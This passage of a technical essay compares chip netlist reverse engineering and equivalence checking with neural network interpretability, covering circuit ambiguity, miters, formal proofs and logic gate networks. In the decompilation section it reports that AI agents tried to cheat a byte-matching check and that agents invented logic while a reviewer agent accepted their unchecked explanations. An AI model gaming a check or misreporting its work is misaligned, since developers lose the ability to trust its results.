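
(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

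No transistor on this chip is specific to Donkey Kong, so it would be misleading to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each is part of something simple, such as an adder, that the processor uses for whatever program it runs. A transistor might matter to only one game because only that game uses a certain operation while starting up. The 1,565 harmless cases are no easier to interpret, since a transistor that is normally on during start-up would appear harmless in this test however important it was.

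Several other methods produced results that looked meaningful but revealed little:

- Clustering transistors by their connections in one region of the chip found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type.
- Some transistors switched more often at certain levels of screen brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation.
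- A test of which regions influence others found some real links but missed an obvious one, from the accumulator to the registers.
- Reducing all the activity to six patterns recovered the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

None of this led to the textbook description of a processor, which fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends values from registers to an arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording partly blame the games, because each one uses most of the processor at once. Removing a transistor would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one, as netlist analysts do.

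Interpretability researchers have more control than this experiment allowed. For instance, Wang's test on repeated random tokens requires little of the model except copying. Even so, the microprocessor study is a good reason to distrust a label like "programming module" when the only evidence for it is that a group of neurons is active on programs.

### Many explanations for one small network

A known answer is also less useful if other answers pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates on average, for a total of 45,543.

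Such numbers are possible because a neuron's activation can take more than two values, and an analyst has to decide which of them count as 1. Consider this smaller network for XOR:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a - \tfrac34 b), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, b - \tfrac34 a), \quad y = 2\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - \tfrac12)$$

| $a$, $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
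| 1, 1 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 |

If ¼ counts as 1, the hidden neurons copy $a$ and $b$, and the output neuron computes XOR. If ¼ counts as 0, the hidden neurons compute "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$", and the output neuron combines them with OR. Both descriptions fit every row. A wire in a netlist carries only 0 or 1, so it doesn't have this ambiguity.

An interchange intervention can distinguish between these two descriptions. We run the network on the input 0, 0 but set $h_1$ to ¼, its value on the input 1, 1. The output should be 1 if the first description is right and 0 if the second is. The network outputs 0, so the second is right.

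However, interventions do not generally rule out all but one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched their network for places where each might be implemented. They found 159 places that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

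Redundancy explains part of this. Synthesis tools try to remove gates that a chip doesn't need, and deleting any gate from the 2-bit adder would make some sum wrong. A trained network often has more neurons than it needs, so different subsets can perform the same task. In these experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues see promise in a stricter rule that would also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They also note that large models may behave differently, though that would need evidence.

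### Tidy netlists and compiled transformers

Tracr's models are unrealistic for much the same reason as unoptimised netlists. Each part of the original design keeps its own gates in the netlist, or its own directions in the model's residual stream. A method that works well on either might rely on a separation that real netlists and trained networks lack.

The gap is probably wider for transformers. A hardware researcher can turn on more optimisations and get a netlist much like those in commercial chips, because the same kind of tool produces both. But Tracr has no setting that produces the weights ordinary training would, because ordinary training doesn't start from a program.

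InterpBench closes some of this gap, but it trains each model towards a circuit that somebody chose. People would probably not have written a program like the one in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds numbers by combining remainders, so a benchmark of written programs can't show how well a method works on mechanisms that people would not expect. InterpBench's models are also tiny, perform one task each and lack the normalisation layers of typical transformers. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on them because they have too few features.

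Gupta and colleagues argue that the benchmark is still useful as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on large ones. That seems reasonable, except perhaps for gradient-based methods. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every intervention test succeeded. This could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC in their comparison. If ordinary networks have larger gradients, a gradient-based method's poor score may result from how they built the benchmark.

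## Proving that a recovered module is equivalent to the original

Purity and similar scores require a list of the true modules. An analyst who has only a netlist can still prove a guess about what a group of gates computes by writing a reference circuit and showing that both give the same outputs for every input. Testing every input is seldom possible. A 32-bit adder has 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second.

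### Searching for a difference

A miter is a circuit that compares two others. It feeds both the same inputs, joins each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate and ORs the results, so its output is 1 exactly when the two circuits' outputs differ. The analyst uses a satisfiability solver to search for an input that makes the miter output 1. If the solver proves there is none, the circuits are equivalent. If it finds one, the analyst can simulate that counterexample to find the mistake.

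For example, a library without XOR gates can build one from four NANDs:

```
n = NAND(a, b)      p = NAND(a, n)
y = NAND(p, q)      q = NAND(b, n)
```

The miter adds the reference `x = XOR(a, b)` and the comparison `d = XOR(x, y)`. A solver can rule out `d = 1` in two cases:

- Suppose `x` is 1 and `y` is 0. A NAND outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, so `p` and `q` are both 1. But exactly one of `a` and `b` is 1, so `n` is 1. If `a` is the one, `p` must be 0, and if `b` is the one, `q` must be 0. Either way there is a contradiction.
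- Suppose `x` is 0 and `y` is 1. Then `p` or `q` is 0. For `p` to be 0, `a` and `n` must both be 1. But `a` and `b` are equal, so `b` is also 1, which makes `n` 0. The same argument rules out `q`.

If the imaging software had connected `q` to `a` instead of `n`, the solver could return `a = 0`, `b = 1`, for which `y` is 0 instead of 1.

Trying the four inputs would be quicker here, but in a larger circuit each step of such an argument can cover a huge number of inputs. Equivalence checkers also split one large proof into many small ones by looking for matching wires inside the two circuits. Two 32-bit adders usually both compute the carry out of every column, so a checker can prove that the lowest carries are equal, treat them as one wire, and move up a column.

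For circuits with flip-flops, the usual method pairs the flip-flops of the two designs and compares only the logic between them. Retiming interferes with the pairing. The retimed 2-bit adder had four flip-flops instead of three, so a checker could not pair them one to one.

### Modules with several functions

A recovered module often has control wires that the reference lacks. Subramanyan and colleagues deal with this when they match whole modules to a library. They take two input words and an output word, cut out the largest block of logic between them, and call any other inputs of the block side inputs. If $X$ stands for the bits of the input words, $Y$ for the side inputs, $C$ for the candidate and $R$ for the reference, the program asks whether

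$$\exists Y \;\forall X:\; C(X, Y) = R(X).$$

In words, is there a setting of the side inputs for which the candidate equals the reference on every pair of words?

Suppose a block adds $a$ and $b$ when a side input $s$ is 0, and subtracts $b$ from $a$ when $s$ is 1. An ordinary miter with $s$ left free would show that the block is not equivalent to a subtractor, because the block adds when $s$ is 0. Checking only that the block and a subtractor agree on some input would be too weak a test, since $a + b$ equals $a - b$ whenever $b$ is 0.

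The order of the quantifiers also matters. A multiplexer outputs either $a$ or $b$, so for every pair of numbers some setting of its select wire gives the larger one, but no single setting does this for all pairs. The multiplexer therefore does not compute a maximum.

A program can solve such a formula by alternating between two ordinary searches, one for a setting and one for inputs on which that setting fails. For the subtractor, it might first guess $s = 0$. The solver could then return $a = 5$, $b = 2$, where the block gives 7 instead of 3. Later guesses must also give the correct result on those inputs, which leaves $s = 1$, and the next search finds no failure.

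This method found the 8-bit arithmetic unit in an open-source version of the 8051 microcontroller. The unit adds, subtracts, rotates or negates depending on its side inputs, so Subramanyan and colleagues could not have found it by assembling bitslices. The solution also includes the control values that select each operation, which the analyst can use as a starting point for reading the control logic.

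A program can sometimes prove what a module does without a complete reference. Counters differ in the logic that resets or enables them, so Subramanyan and colleagues leave that logic unspecified. For each bit, their program works out when that bit changes and when it keeps its value, given the lower bits. A solver then checks that the same reset and enable conditions apply to all the bits. The program found five counters in the 8051 this way.

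### Why multipliers are hard

These methods often fail on multipliers because two correct designs may have few internal wires in common. A 32-bit multiplier produces 32 rows of bits, one for each bit of the second number, and designers can choose the order in which to add them. The sums $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b + c)$ are equal, but one circuit computes $a + b$ as an intermediate result and the other computes $b + c$. With 32 rows there are many more such differences, so the checker has to compare large parts of the circuits at once.

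Binary decision diagrams do not solve the problem. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bits of a product grows exponentially with the width of the numbers being multiplied.

Algebraic methods treat each wire as a number that happens to be 0 or 1. AND then becomes $xy$, and XOR becomes $x + y - 2xy$. If two bits $x$ and $y$ have the sum bit $s$ and the carry $c$, the products cancel:

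$$2c + s = 2xy + (x + y - 2xy) = x + y.$$

This is enough to verify a 2-bit multiplier, whose output bits from high to low are `m3`, `m2`, `m1` and `p0`:

```
p0 = AND(a0, b0)    p1 = AND(a1, b0)
p2 = AND(a0, b1)    p3 = AND(a1, b1)
m1 = XOR(p1, p2)    k  = AND(p1, p2)
m2 = XOR(p3, k)     m3 = AND(p3, k)
```

Starting from the value of the output, the checker works back towards the inputs:

$$\begin{aligned}
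8m_3 + 4m_2 + 2m_1 + p_0 &= 4(p_3 + k) + 2m_1 + p_0 \\
&= 4p_3 + 2(p_1 + p_2) + p_0 \\
&= (2a_1 + a_0)(2b_1 + b_0).
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the product of the two numbers, so the circuit is correct. The checker compares the circuit with a formula, so it doesn't need a second multiplier with similar internal wires.

Optimisation during synthesis can delay the cancellation of the products by merging gates so that a carry and its sum bit no longer appear as separate wires. The polynomial can then grow too large to handle. Recovering a multiplier's full adders, as BoolE does, therefore helps to prove that the circuit multiplies, as well as to recognise it as a multiplier. Some tools combine the two approaches, using a satisfiability solver for parts such as the final adder and algebra for the rest.

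### Recompiling to identical bytes

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) describes matching decompilation, in which software reverse engineers write source code that the original compiler, with the original settings, turns into exactly the same bytes as the shipped program. Comparing bytes is a stricter test than a miter, because two functions can behave identically and still compile to different instructions. The comparison also takes little compute, so an AI agent can keep trying for hours without a person grading each attempt.

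*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project to rebuild a 2009 shooter that shows how much the check matters. The project started with three agents that decompiled the game and one that reviewed their work. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, and it could start and load maps. The code was readable, but the agents had used incorrect types, invented some logic and removed other logic. The reviewer had often accepted the explanations that other agents left in comments without checking them against the original. Heumann blames the lack of a definition of correctness, and decided that the project needed an automatic pass-or-fail test.

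According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* (October 2026), the agents rebuilding a game's code at first tried to cheat the byte-for-byte check that the developer added. The rebuilt code now contains 99% of the game's functions, and 83% match the original exactly.

Decompiled code can compile to the same bytes as the original and still explain it poorly. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games and wants matching code to look like something a developer of the time might have written. A miter has the same limitation, since it can prove that a recovered module is equivalent to the original but not that the module is a good explanation of it.

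Netlists are a better comparison for neural networks because a miter checks whether two circuits produce the same outputs, regardless of how each works inside. Exact verification alone would not give them this advantage. An interpretability researcher who describes a network as an adder needs a check that compares only outputs, because nobody expects the description to reproduce the network's weights.

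### Three meanings of equivalence for a network

For a network that works with real numbers, equivalence could mean exact equality on every input, a difference below some limit throughout a region of inputs, or agreement on average over a set of data. The small XOR network from the previous section shows how far apart these are:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a - \tfrac34 b), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, b - \tfrac34 a), \quad y = 2\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - \tfrac12)$$

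Suppose an analyst describes the network as computing $|a - b|$. The description is exactly right on data where both inputs are always 0 or 1. If each input can be up to 0.1 away from 0 or 1, the network's output differs from $|a - b|$ by at most 0.2. With no limit on the inputs, the difference can be large. For example, when $a = 10$ and $b = 0$, the network outputs 19, while $|a - b|$ is 10.

Exact equality is a reasonable goal for networks with few possible inputs, such as those trained on modular addition. It is usually unrealistic for a circuit found by removing parts of a network, because the removed parts nearly always contributed at least a little. Average agreement is easy to measure but can miss a rare input on which the circuit and the network behave quite differently.

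### Bounding the difference over a region

In neural network verification, the researcher specifies a region of inputs and an output that would count as a failure, and the verifier either proves that no input in the region produces that output or finds one that does. If all the neurons use $\max(0, \cdot)$, each is either off or on, and behaves linearly when on, so a program can in principle settle the question by checking every combination of on and off. With 100 neurons that could be on or off within the region, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

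Verifiers therefore usually calculate bounds. The simplest method calculates a separate range for each neuron's value. Suppose $a$ and $b$ in the XOR network each lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Then $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0.075 and 0.425, their sum is at most 0.85, and $y$ is at most 0.7. But $y$ never actually exceeds 0.1. The bound is loose because raising $a$ increases $h_1$ but reduces $h_2$, and the separate ranges do not include this relationship. Better verifiers keep track of linear relations between neurons and split the input region into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose.

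Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such a verifier to build what amounts to a miter for networks. They join the full network to a copy of a proposed circuit, give both the same input, and hold everything outside the circuit constant in the copy. The verifier then tries to prove that the outputs differ by no more than a set limit, rather than that they are equal, for every input in a small region around each chosen image.

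Their search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal that passes the test. They compared this with a version of the search that tests each removal only on sample inputs. The table gives averages over 100 circuits for each task. The components are neurons in the digit task and image filters in the other tasks.

| Task | Components, sampled | Components, certified | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per certified circuit |
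|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Small colour photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit held throughout its region, and most needed only a few more components than the circuits found by sampling. Certification took much longer than the sampled search, which averaged less than a third of a second.

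Holding the rest of the network constant is also somewhat arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which the parts outside the circuit could take any values that some input in the region would produce. Circuits found by setting those parts to zero or to their averages passed between 33% and 63% of the time, depending on the task and method.

These guarantees apply only near the chosen images, and the networks are small ones from the field's standard benchmarks. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, but they acknowledge that current verification methods remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

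### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Knowing how a network works makes it easier to prove claims about its behavior on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, that had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

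The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 49, 49, 49, 50, the number 50 therefore gets slightly more than half the attention.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights. They also proved that each program gives a valid minimum for any model of this type. The length of the proof for a particular model is then roughly the amount of calculation the program does.

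| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's paths and check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what attention does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It covers the remaining inputs by assuming the worst case for how their numbers are ordered and combined.

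These proofs resemble an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of a model to whatever values would hurt accuracy most. An explanation that leaves out something important therefore gives a weak guarantee, even if it seems to work on typical inputs. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation, and cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

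A worst-case guarantee can also understate how good an explanation is. In these transformers, the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention, has almost no effect. One proof that simplified this path guaranteed 63.3% accuracy, but a cruder bound on the errors lowered the guarantee to 0.0003%.

Such errors add up in larger models. If 20 components each contribute random noise of size 0.1, the total is typically about 0.45 because much of the noise cancels. If the cancellation can't be proved, the error bound has to allow for the worst-case total of 2. Gross and colleagues regard the build-up of unstructured errors as a key obstacle to compact proofs, and a language model has far more components than the transformers they studied.

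### How hard it is to find the right circuit

Researchers have to find a circuit before they can check it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find one in a multilayer perceptron. They proved that one version of the problem, finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's output on one particular input, is NP-complete, like satisfiability. No known method solves all such problems quickly, but researchers could translate them for a satisfiability solver, which often works well in practice.

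It is harder still to decide whether there is a set of neurons whose circuit matches the network on every input. This question has the same "there exists... for all" form as the one used to match modules in a netlist, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is complete for the corresponding complexity class, $\Sigma_2^p$. The problem stays hard even for shallow networks, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably get close to the smallest circuit.

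Researchers can make the task easier by accepting a circuit that is less than minimal. Hadad and colleagues illustrate the options with a network that XORs together six parts:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The output is always $x_2$, because everything except $v_1$ cancels or is zero.

| Circuit | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|
| All six parts | Removing at least one part, such as $v_1$, breaks it |
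| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Removing any one part breaks it, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it |
| $v_1$ | No smaller circuit works |

Adolfi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for the weakest kind in the table, where the circuit has to match the network on one input. They suggest this helps explain the mixed results of ACDC, which removes one connection at a time. Such a method can find a circuit with some essential parts but is unlikely to find a minimal one in general. For the same reason, a circuit that works on the test data may fail elsewhere.

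The results from Adolfi and colleagues describe the worst case. Engineers routinely prove two netlists equivalent, even though in the worst case this is as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable. They can do so because real designs have regular structure and the two netlists have matching internal wires. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the problem easier, but Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

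### Nothing to compare with

A large calculation and a missing specification are separate problems. A 64-bit multiplier has a one-line specification but can be very hard to verify. For an unfamiliar block of control logic with four inputs, an analyst can quickly list all 16 cases and still not know whether they are what the designer wanted.

The transformers that pick the largest of four numbers have a clear specification, so better proof methods could extend that work to longer lists. Nobody has specified the right output for most of what a language model does. Gross and colleagues' approach can bound any formally defined measure of performance, including the error in predicting the next token, but a low error would not show that the model gives honest advice.

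Hadad and colleagues need no specification because they compare a circuit with the network it came from. Their proof shows that the circuit is a faithful copy in the chosen region, so it also reproduces any mistakes or planted backdoor that affect the output there. Someone still has to work out what the circuit does and decide whether it should do it.

A partial specification is sometimes enough. To identify a decoder, Subramanyan and colleagues prove that each output can be 1 and that no two outputs are ever 1 together, without specifying which input selects which output. A researcher could similarly try to prove that a model's decision about a loan stays the same when only the applicant's name changes. But this works only for properties with an exact definition. "Never help with a harmful request" has none, so even a faster verifier could not prove that a model follows it.

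## Trained networks that are themselves netlists

A language model differs from a chip in two ways that matter for netlist tools. Nobody designed its internal parts, and its neurons compute with real numbers instead of bits. Researchers have removed the second difference by training networks that consist of logic gates or translate exactly into them. A netlist tool could read one of these networks directly.

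### Neurons that count matches

A binarized neural network restricts every weight and activation to +1 or −1. A neuron with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ outputs +1 when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b \ge 0,$$

and −1 otherwise. Each product is +1 if the input equals the weight and −1 if it doesn't. With −1 written as 0, this is an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs match their weights, the products add up to $2m - n$. The neuron therefore only has to count matches and compare the count with a threshold.

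Once training has fixed the weights, an XNOR with a weight of +1 is a wire, and one with a weight of −1 is an inverter. The rest of the neuron is a counter and a comparison. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) estimate that large neurons need about eight gates per weight. They also note that many networks described as binarized keep some values at higher precision, so only part of the computation is binary.

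To check a fully binarized network, a researcher turns each neuron into statements for a satisfiability solver. A neuron that outputs 1 when at least two of three inputs are 1 needs six statements. For each pair of inputs, if both are 1 the output is 1, and if both are 0 the output is 0. A majority neuron with 101 inputs would need more than 10²⁹ such statements, so a practical encoding adds variables that keep a running count. With OR written as + and AND as multiplication,

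$$r_{i,j} = r_{i-1,j} + r_{i-1,j-1}\,m_i,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if input $i$ matches its weight, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if at least $j$ of the first $i$ inputs match. About 5,000 of these variables are enough for the 101-input neuron.

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska and colleagues, 2017) was among the first papers to encode whole networks as logical formulas. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017), published the following month, shows how much the encoding matters. Its encoding lets neurons in the same layer share any counting they have in common. In one test, the solver had to find an image that gave two classes high scores at once. For a network with three layers of 100 neurons, the solver took 11 minutes with sharing and had not finished after 90 minutes without it. For three layers of 1,000 neurons, it took about 10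 minutes with sharing and ran out of memory without it.

Later work has concentrated on the solver. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, looked for faster exact methods, and *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) builds the counting constraints into the solver. According to the 2025 paper, tools based on bounds still handle much larger networks but have repeatedly given wrong answers in the field's annual competition.

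### A carry or a vote

A binarized neuron with three inputs, weights of +1 and no constant outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1. A full adder's carry output computes the same function, so a component matcher would label the neuron as arithmetic. In an image classifier, though, the inputs might be detectors for fur, whiskers and pointed ears, and the neuron might indicate a cat when at least two of those features are detected.

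On a chip, an analyst can often settle this by checking whether the matches form a carry chain. That test is weaker for a trained network. Suppose one such neuron reads $a_0$, $b_0$ and $c$, and a second reads the first neuron's output along with $a_1$ and $b_1$. The second neuron outputs 1 exactly when

$$2a_1 + 2b_1 + a_0 + b_0 + c \ge 4.$$

This is the carry out of a 2-bit addition, and also a majority vote in which $a_1$ and $b_1$ have two votes each and the other inputs have one. The two descriptions agree on all 32 input combinations, so an equivalence proof gives no reason to prefer either one.

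The surrounding wires might help, because a full adder also produces a sum bit. This bit is the XOR of the same three wires, which a single binarized neuron cannot compute. But a missing sum bit doesn't rule out arithmetic, because a carry chain can compare two numbers without producing sum bits. With $b_0$ and $b_1$ inverted and $c$ set to 1, the chain above outputs 1 when $a$ is at least as large as $b$. To tell a comparison from a vote, the analyst has to know what the inputs stand for. On a chip, the inputs may lead back to a register, but in a classifier the analyst has to work out what each input responds to, which is again the problem of finding features.

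Each neuron in a binarized network has one truth table, and only its purpose is in doubt. In a real-valued network, even the gates are ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 logic formulas for XOR and found that four of them fitted the same trained network.

Larger binarized neurons would cause a different problem for a matcher. Each contains a counter built from full adders, so the matcher would correctly report thousands of adders. But these adders come from the translation, so an untrained network would have just as many.

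### Learning which gate to use

In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) trained networks made of logic gates from the start. Each node has two inputs, chosen at random before training and then fixed. Training determines only which gate each node uses. A two-input truth table has four rows, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible gates, including some that ignore one or both inputs.

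Gradient descent cannot work with hard choices between gates, so during training each gate becomes a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. The formula gives the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independent and are 1 with probabilities $a$ and $b$:

| Gate | Formula | At $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.8$ | At $a = 1$, $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $ab$ | 0.72 | 1 |
| OR | $a + b - ab$ | 0.98 | 1 |
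| XOR | $a + b - 2ab$ | 0.26 | 0 |
| Pass on $a$ | $a$ | 0.90 | 1 |

Each node also holds 16 trainable numbers $w_i$, which determine how much of each gate $f_i$ it uses:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{i=0}^{15} p_i\, f_i(a,b), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}.$$

After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest $p_i$, and all values become 0 or 1. To classify an image, the network divides its final outputs into one group per class, counts the 1s in each group and picks the class with the highest count. Petersen and colleagues built adders to do this counting, so a component matcher would find some arithmetic components at the end of the circuit.

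In a four-layer network trained to classify small photographs, the two middle layers had more gates that pass on or invert one input, while XOR and XNOR were the most common gates in the last layer. XOR gates are awkward to interpret because whether one input raises or lowers the output depends on the other.

### The gap that fixing opens

Suppose a node is 60% AND and 40% XOR, and its inputs are 0.9 and 0.8. During training it outputs 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.26, or about 0.54. Fixing the node as an AND gate raises the output to 0.72, and rounding its inputs to 1 then raises the output to 1. The next node was trained on a signal near one half and now receives a 1.

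Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, calls the change caused by choosing one gate the selection gap and the change caused by evaluating it on bits the computation gap, which are 0.18 and 0.28 in the example. Kim removes the selection gap by using a single gate per node in the forward pass during training. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, add random noise to the choice of gate instead. They found that almost half of an ordinary gate network goes unused. The noise eliminated the unused gates, reduced the loss from fixing by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster.

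*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that the problem can remain even when every node strongly prefers one gate. Suppose 1,000 nodes are each 99% "always 0" and 1% "always 1", and the correct total is 10. During training the total is exactly 10. After each node is fixed to its preferred gate, they all output 0, so the network outputs 0 instead of 10. With more nodes, each preference could be even stronger and the error would be the same.

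In Gerlach's experiments with one small design, fixing the gates only after training gave 64.6% accuracy on the photographs. Fixing them all at once before training ended gave 66.4%, about the same as a more elaborate method that estimated how each choice would affect the result. Gerlach suggests that the main benefit comes from letting the network adapt to the fixed gates during the rest of training.

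### Accuracy and size

Random wiring works poorly for images because a gate's two inputs may come from unrelated parts of the picture. In the 2024 paper, Petersen and colleagues replaced the filters of a convolutional network with small trees of gates that slide across the image, each taking a few nearby points as input. They also started every node with about 90% of its mixture on the gate that passes on the first input, so that signals are preserved through many layers. Starting from random mixtures instead lowered one network's accuracy from 85% to 76%.

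| Network | Task | Gates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wiring, 2022 | Handwritten digits | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| Random wiring, 2022 | Small photographs, ten classes | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| Convolutional, 2024 | Handwritten digits | 1.27 million | 99.35% |
| Convolutional, 2024 | Small photographs, ten classes | 61 million | 86.29% |

A binarized network with the same accuracy as the network in the last row needs 1.78 billion gates, 29 times as many. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) describes a recurrent version of logic gate networks. Once the gates of such a network are fixed, its states are exact bit patterns, so a tool like REFSM-SAT could in principle list its transitions without dividing up a continuous space.

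Researchers have also reduced the compute needed for training. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) represents each gate by its truth table, which shrinks the trainable model to a quarter of the size. It also needs 8.5 times fewer training steps. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) learns the wiring as well as the gates.

Logic gate networks remain difficult to scale up. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that widening a convolutional gate network mostly produced near-copies of trees it already had. Quadrupling the width cut the average difference between two trees' truth tables from 3.05 rows to 1.86. They added a small gate circuit that picks a group of gates for each image. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, this raised accuracy from 10.55% to 13.35%, which is still very low. Making the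 networks deeper did not help. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) proposes a different layout for deep networks, in which every gate keeps a link to the hidden layers before it and to the original input. Park and colleagues say that reaching the scale of language models is still challenging.

Even the successful networks are large by the standards of reverse engineering. The 2022 network for handwritten digits has slightly more gates than the commercial-scale system-on-chip that Subramanyan and colleagues analysed. The best network for small photographs has about 160 times as many. *Two-Stage Unit Tying for Simplifying Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* notes that these circuits often don't fit on an FPGA. Its method shrinks them by forcing some gates to 0 or 1 and removing the logic this makes unnecessary, which loses some accuracy.

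### Proving that a decision is fair

Because a fixed gate network is already a logical formula, a solver can prove things about it without an approximation. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, who call the architecture "netlist-like", tested whether a network's decisions depend on a person's gender, ethnicity or age. They joined two copies of the network, much as a miter joins two circuits, and gave the solver this condition:

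$$\forall x, x':\;\; x \text{ and } x' \text{ differ only in the sensitive attribute, and } \operatorname{conf}(x) > \kappa \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x').$$

Here conf is the fraction of the final outputs equal to 1 that belong to the winning class. The solver looks for two people who break the rule. Kresse and colleagues repeated the search with different values of $\kappa$ and found how confident a network must be before its decision is guaranteed not to change.

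The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and were trained on five datasets on topics such as income and credit. For one network that predicted credit risk, with 50 gates per layer, the solver proved that changing only an applicant's age could never change the decision. Each query about that network took less than 10 seconds. But after eight hours, the solver still had not solved most of the credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. In tests on income data, enlarging the last layer slowed the solver far more than enlarging the earlier ones. The last layer determines how many outputs the solver has to count and compare, so counting may be a larger obstacle than the learned gates.

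These proofs don't explain how a network reaches its decisions. Kresse and colleagues could write the condition without knowing what any gate was for. They also worked with at most 900 gates, while the networks in the table above have hundreds of thousands or millions.

### Distilling a network into gates

If gate networks are hard to train, an ordinary network might be able to teach them. In distillation, a "student" network learns to copy the output probabilities of a trained "teacher". Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, tried this with gate networks whose wiring is also trainable, which they say nobody had studied before. The student minimises

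$$\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE},$$

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, CE penalises wrong answers and $\alpha$ balances the two. The temperature $T$ softens the probabilities in the first term. If the teacher's scores for two classes are 4 and 0, its probabilities are 98% and 2%. At $T = 4$ they become 73% and 27%, which gives the student more information about how close the decision was.

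Suh and Jha compared four ways of doing this on 20 datasets. The table shows the best result of the four for some of those datasets, which makes distillation look slightly better than it is. The accuracy figures weight every class equally.

| Dataset | Teacher | Gate network alone | Distilled gate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% |
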